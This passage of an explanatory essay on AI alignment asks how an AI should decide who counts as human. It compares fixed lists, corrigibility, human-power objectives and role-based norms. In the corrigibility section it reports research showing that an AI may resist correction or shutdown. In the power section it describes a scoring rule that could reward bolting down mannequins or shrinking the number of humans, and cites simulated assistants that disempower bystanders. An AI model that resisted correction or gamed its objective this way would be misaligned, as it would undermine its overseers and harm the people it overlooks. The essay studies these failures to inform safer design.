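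An AI that serves whoever is alive also gives people a reason to change who is alive. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that someone could try to change a society's combined values through fertility policy or even genocide.

Arbital describes a safeguard for a case much like Ruth's, in which 90 per cent of people would happily let others create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would work out what everyone's extrapolated wishes recommend, then check whether the project's contributors would approve, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. If they wouldn't, it would repeat the process without any part of people's wishes that would ignore others' welfare if given the power to. If the contributors still wouldn't approve, the AI would shut down. This might save Ruth, but it leaves her fate to an even smaller group, which might contain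 no uploads.

Moret admits that starting with all sentient beings may not be best in practice, because it could provoke a backlash that left animals and digital minds worse off. For mistakes about who is human, a starting list that can be corrected is clearly better than a fixed one. Correction works well for people whom the first members know and want to include, such as their own children, but badly for people they don't know exist.

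### Staying open to correction

Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it, change its goal or shut it down. If a corrigible AI had listed a mannequin as a person, it would take the mannequin off the list when a shop assistant explained that it was plastic.

Russell's machines should accept correction because they are unsure of their goal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a result by Carey that such an AI may still resist correction if its designers have specified the uncertainty wrongly. The same could happen with its beliefs about who is human. If the AI assigns zero probability to there being a person under the coats, then by the rules of probability no evidence can raise it, not even a shout. The designers must therefore leave the AI some doubt about who is human as well as about what humans want.

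The AI must also know whom to listen to. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an ideal agent that serves one "principal". When the principal angrily asks whether the agent crumpled a piece of paper, the agent answers honestly, because this helps the principal correct it. The example assumes that the agent knows who its principal is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. According to the paper, building agents that accept legitimate correction and still refuse misuse is an unsolved problem.

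Even someone with legitimate authority to correct an AI may make its list of who counts as human worse. In Asimov's fiction, the Solarians used a legitimate channel to narrow their robots' definition of "human". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people could use a correction to replace an AI's goal of benefiting society with one that serves private interests. It advises care over which channels for corrections exist, who may use them and what they may change.

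Designers could partly solve this by letting anyone make the AI pause but only authorised people change its list of who counts as human. A demolition robot that detects a shout of "There's someone in here!" should then stop, even if it classifies the voice as a radio. Suppose crushing a person is 50 times as bad as stopping. Stopping is then worthwhile if more than one shout in 50 is genuine. Pranksters could delay the work but not change the list.

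With this arrangement, Ruth could raise the alarm without first proving she was human. A baby's crying could also trigger a pause, although an adult would have to explain what was wrong. The man under the coats is safe only if he wakes up or someone else knows he is there. If the AI has already done something irreversible, a correction comes too late.

### Increasing people's power instead of satisfying their preferences

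Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. Its goal is to increase human power, which is roughly the number of goals each person could achieve if they chose to. For each person, the AI calculates

X = Σ (chance of achieving each possible goal)²

Someone who could be certain of achieving any one of eight goals has an X of 8. In simplified form, the AI then tries to keep the following total as low as possible:

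D = Σ 1/X, summed over all humans

A person with eight options adds 1/8 to D, while a person with only one adds 1, so the AI gives most weight to the least powerful. If a plan leaves someone with one option instead of two, D rises by 1/2. Giving more options to another person who has two can't make up for this, however many are added, because it lowers D by less than 1/2.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way, although it never knew where the human wanted to go.

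This goal works well for the baby at the top of the stairs because the AI doesn't have to decide whether the baby wants the cat or wants to fall. A fall could destroy most of the baby's future options, so an AI that looks far enough ahead has a reason to keep the gate shut. The goal also gives the baby more weight because the baby has little power.

But the formula still needs a list of humans, which Heitzig and Potham take as given. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), leaves the training of the world model outside its scope. Both papers acknowledge that identifying who counts as human may become a problem in very large settings, and the earlier one adds that any other approach to alignment would face the same problem.

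A mannequin on the list would look like a very powerless human. If it always stayed in one place, it would add 1 to D. Suppose instead that staff moved it at random among 8 places, and that those places were its possible goals. Its X would then be 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, and it would add 8 to D. Bolting it to the floor would reduce that 8 to 1, lowering D by 7. Doubling a shopper's options from 8 to 16 lowers D by only 1/16, so the AI would value bolting down one mannequin as much as doubling the options of 112 shoppers.

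Anyone missing from the list can lose power without affecting D. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied a similar situation in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase only the user's power, which they defined as how much the user's actions affected what happened later. In 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less power than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. These figures don't measure how much power the bystander lost, and the grids were far simpler than a real home. The rate also varied greatly with the assistant's exact objective, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

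An AI with this goal has no reason to mass-produce mannequins, because every extra "human" adds to D. It could instead have a reason to reduce the number of humans. If the AI updated its list as it went along, D would fall whenever a powerless person disappeared from it. The designers would have to make sure that the AI treated a death as a complete loss of power, not as one fewer person.

Uploads could also dominate the total. A village of 1,000 people with eight options each adds 125 to D. Ruth could get most of the AI's attention by running 1,000 copies of herself and restricting each to two options, because the copies would add 500.

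### Norms that suit the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that AI should satisfy preferences, and would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role. They imagine many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for it, rather than one AI serving humanity's combined preferences.

Many roles don't require a list of humans. A good translator translates accurately, however many people there are in the world. A cleaning robot could follow the norm "check bedding before you lift it", which would protect a sleeper even if the robot didn't know anyone was there. If it mistook a mannequin for a customer, it might say "excuse me" and go round. It would have no reason to make more mannequins, because it wouldn't be trying to increase a total.

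Other roles do require an AI to count people. An AI that plans a city's housing must estimate how many people need homes, and if it misses rough sleepers, it will plan too few. An AI that controls more needs norms that specify more fully how it treats everybody.

People must also agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that "all relevant stakeholders" should negotiate them, so someone must still decide whom to include. In Baum's example, a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, so people affected by its pollution have no say. One study that Baum cites found that programming alone could change such cars' energy efficiency by 13 per cent. A baby would need a parent to speak for it in these negotiations, and Ruth would need the others to accept her as a stakeholder. But people would decide whom to include themselves, for one role at a time, and could change their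 decision later.

Designers could combine several of these remedies, for example by starting the list with everyone alive, adding each child at birth, letting anyone trigger a pause, and requiring a search before any irreversible act. That would cover most mistakes about living humans, though Ruth would still have only the rights that the people on the list chose to give her.

| Remedy | Mannequin counted as a person | Missed person | Infant | Upload |
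|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include doubtful cases | Gets full weight, and cheap copies can swamp people | Helps only if the AI has some doubt | Included | Included, but so is every copy |
| Fixed list | Stays on the list, but no new ones can join | Left out permanently | Included only if born before launch | Depends on a rule of succession |
| First members add others | They can remove it unless fakes outnumber them | Needs a member to notice and agree | Included, or added at birth | Depends on the members' goodwill |
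| Continued correction | Someone can point out the mistake | Needs to raise the alarm or have someone do it | Needs an adult to explain | Can raise the alarm if anyone may do so |
| Increase human power | Can outweigh many real people | May lose power at no cost to the AI's score | Strongly protected if listed | Restricted copies can dominate |
| Norms for a role | Usually a minor nuisance | Protected if the norms require checks | Needs someone to speak for it | Depends on who negotiates the norms |
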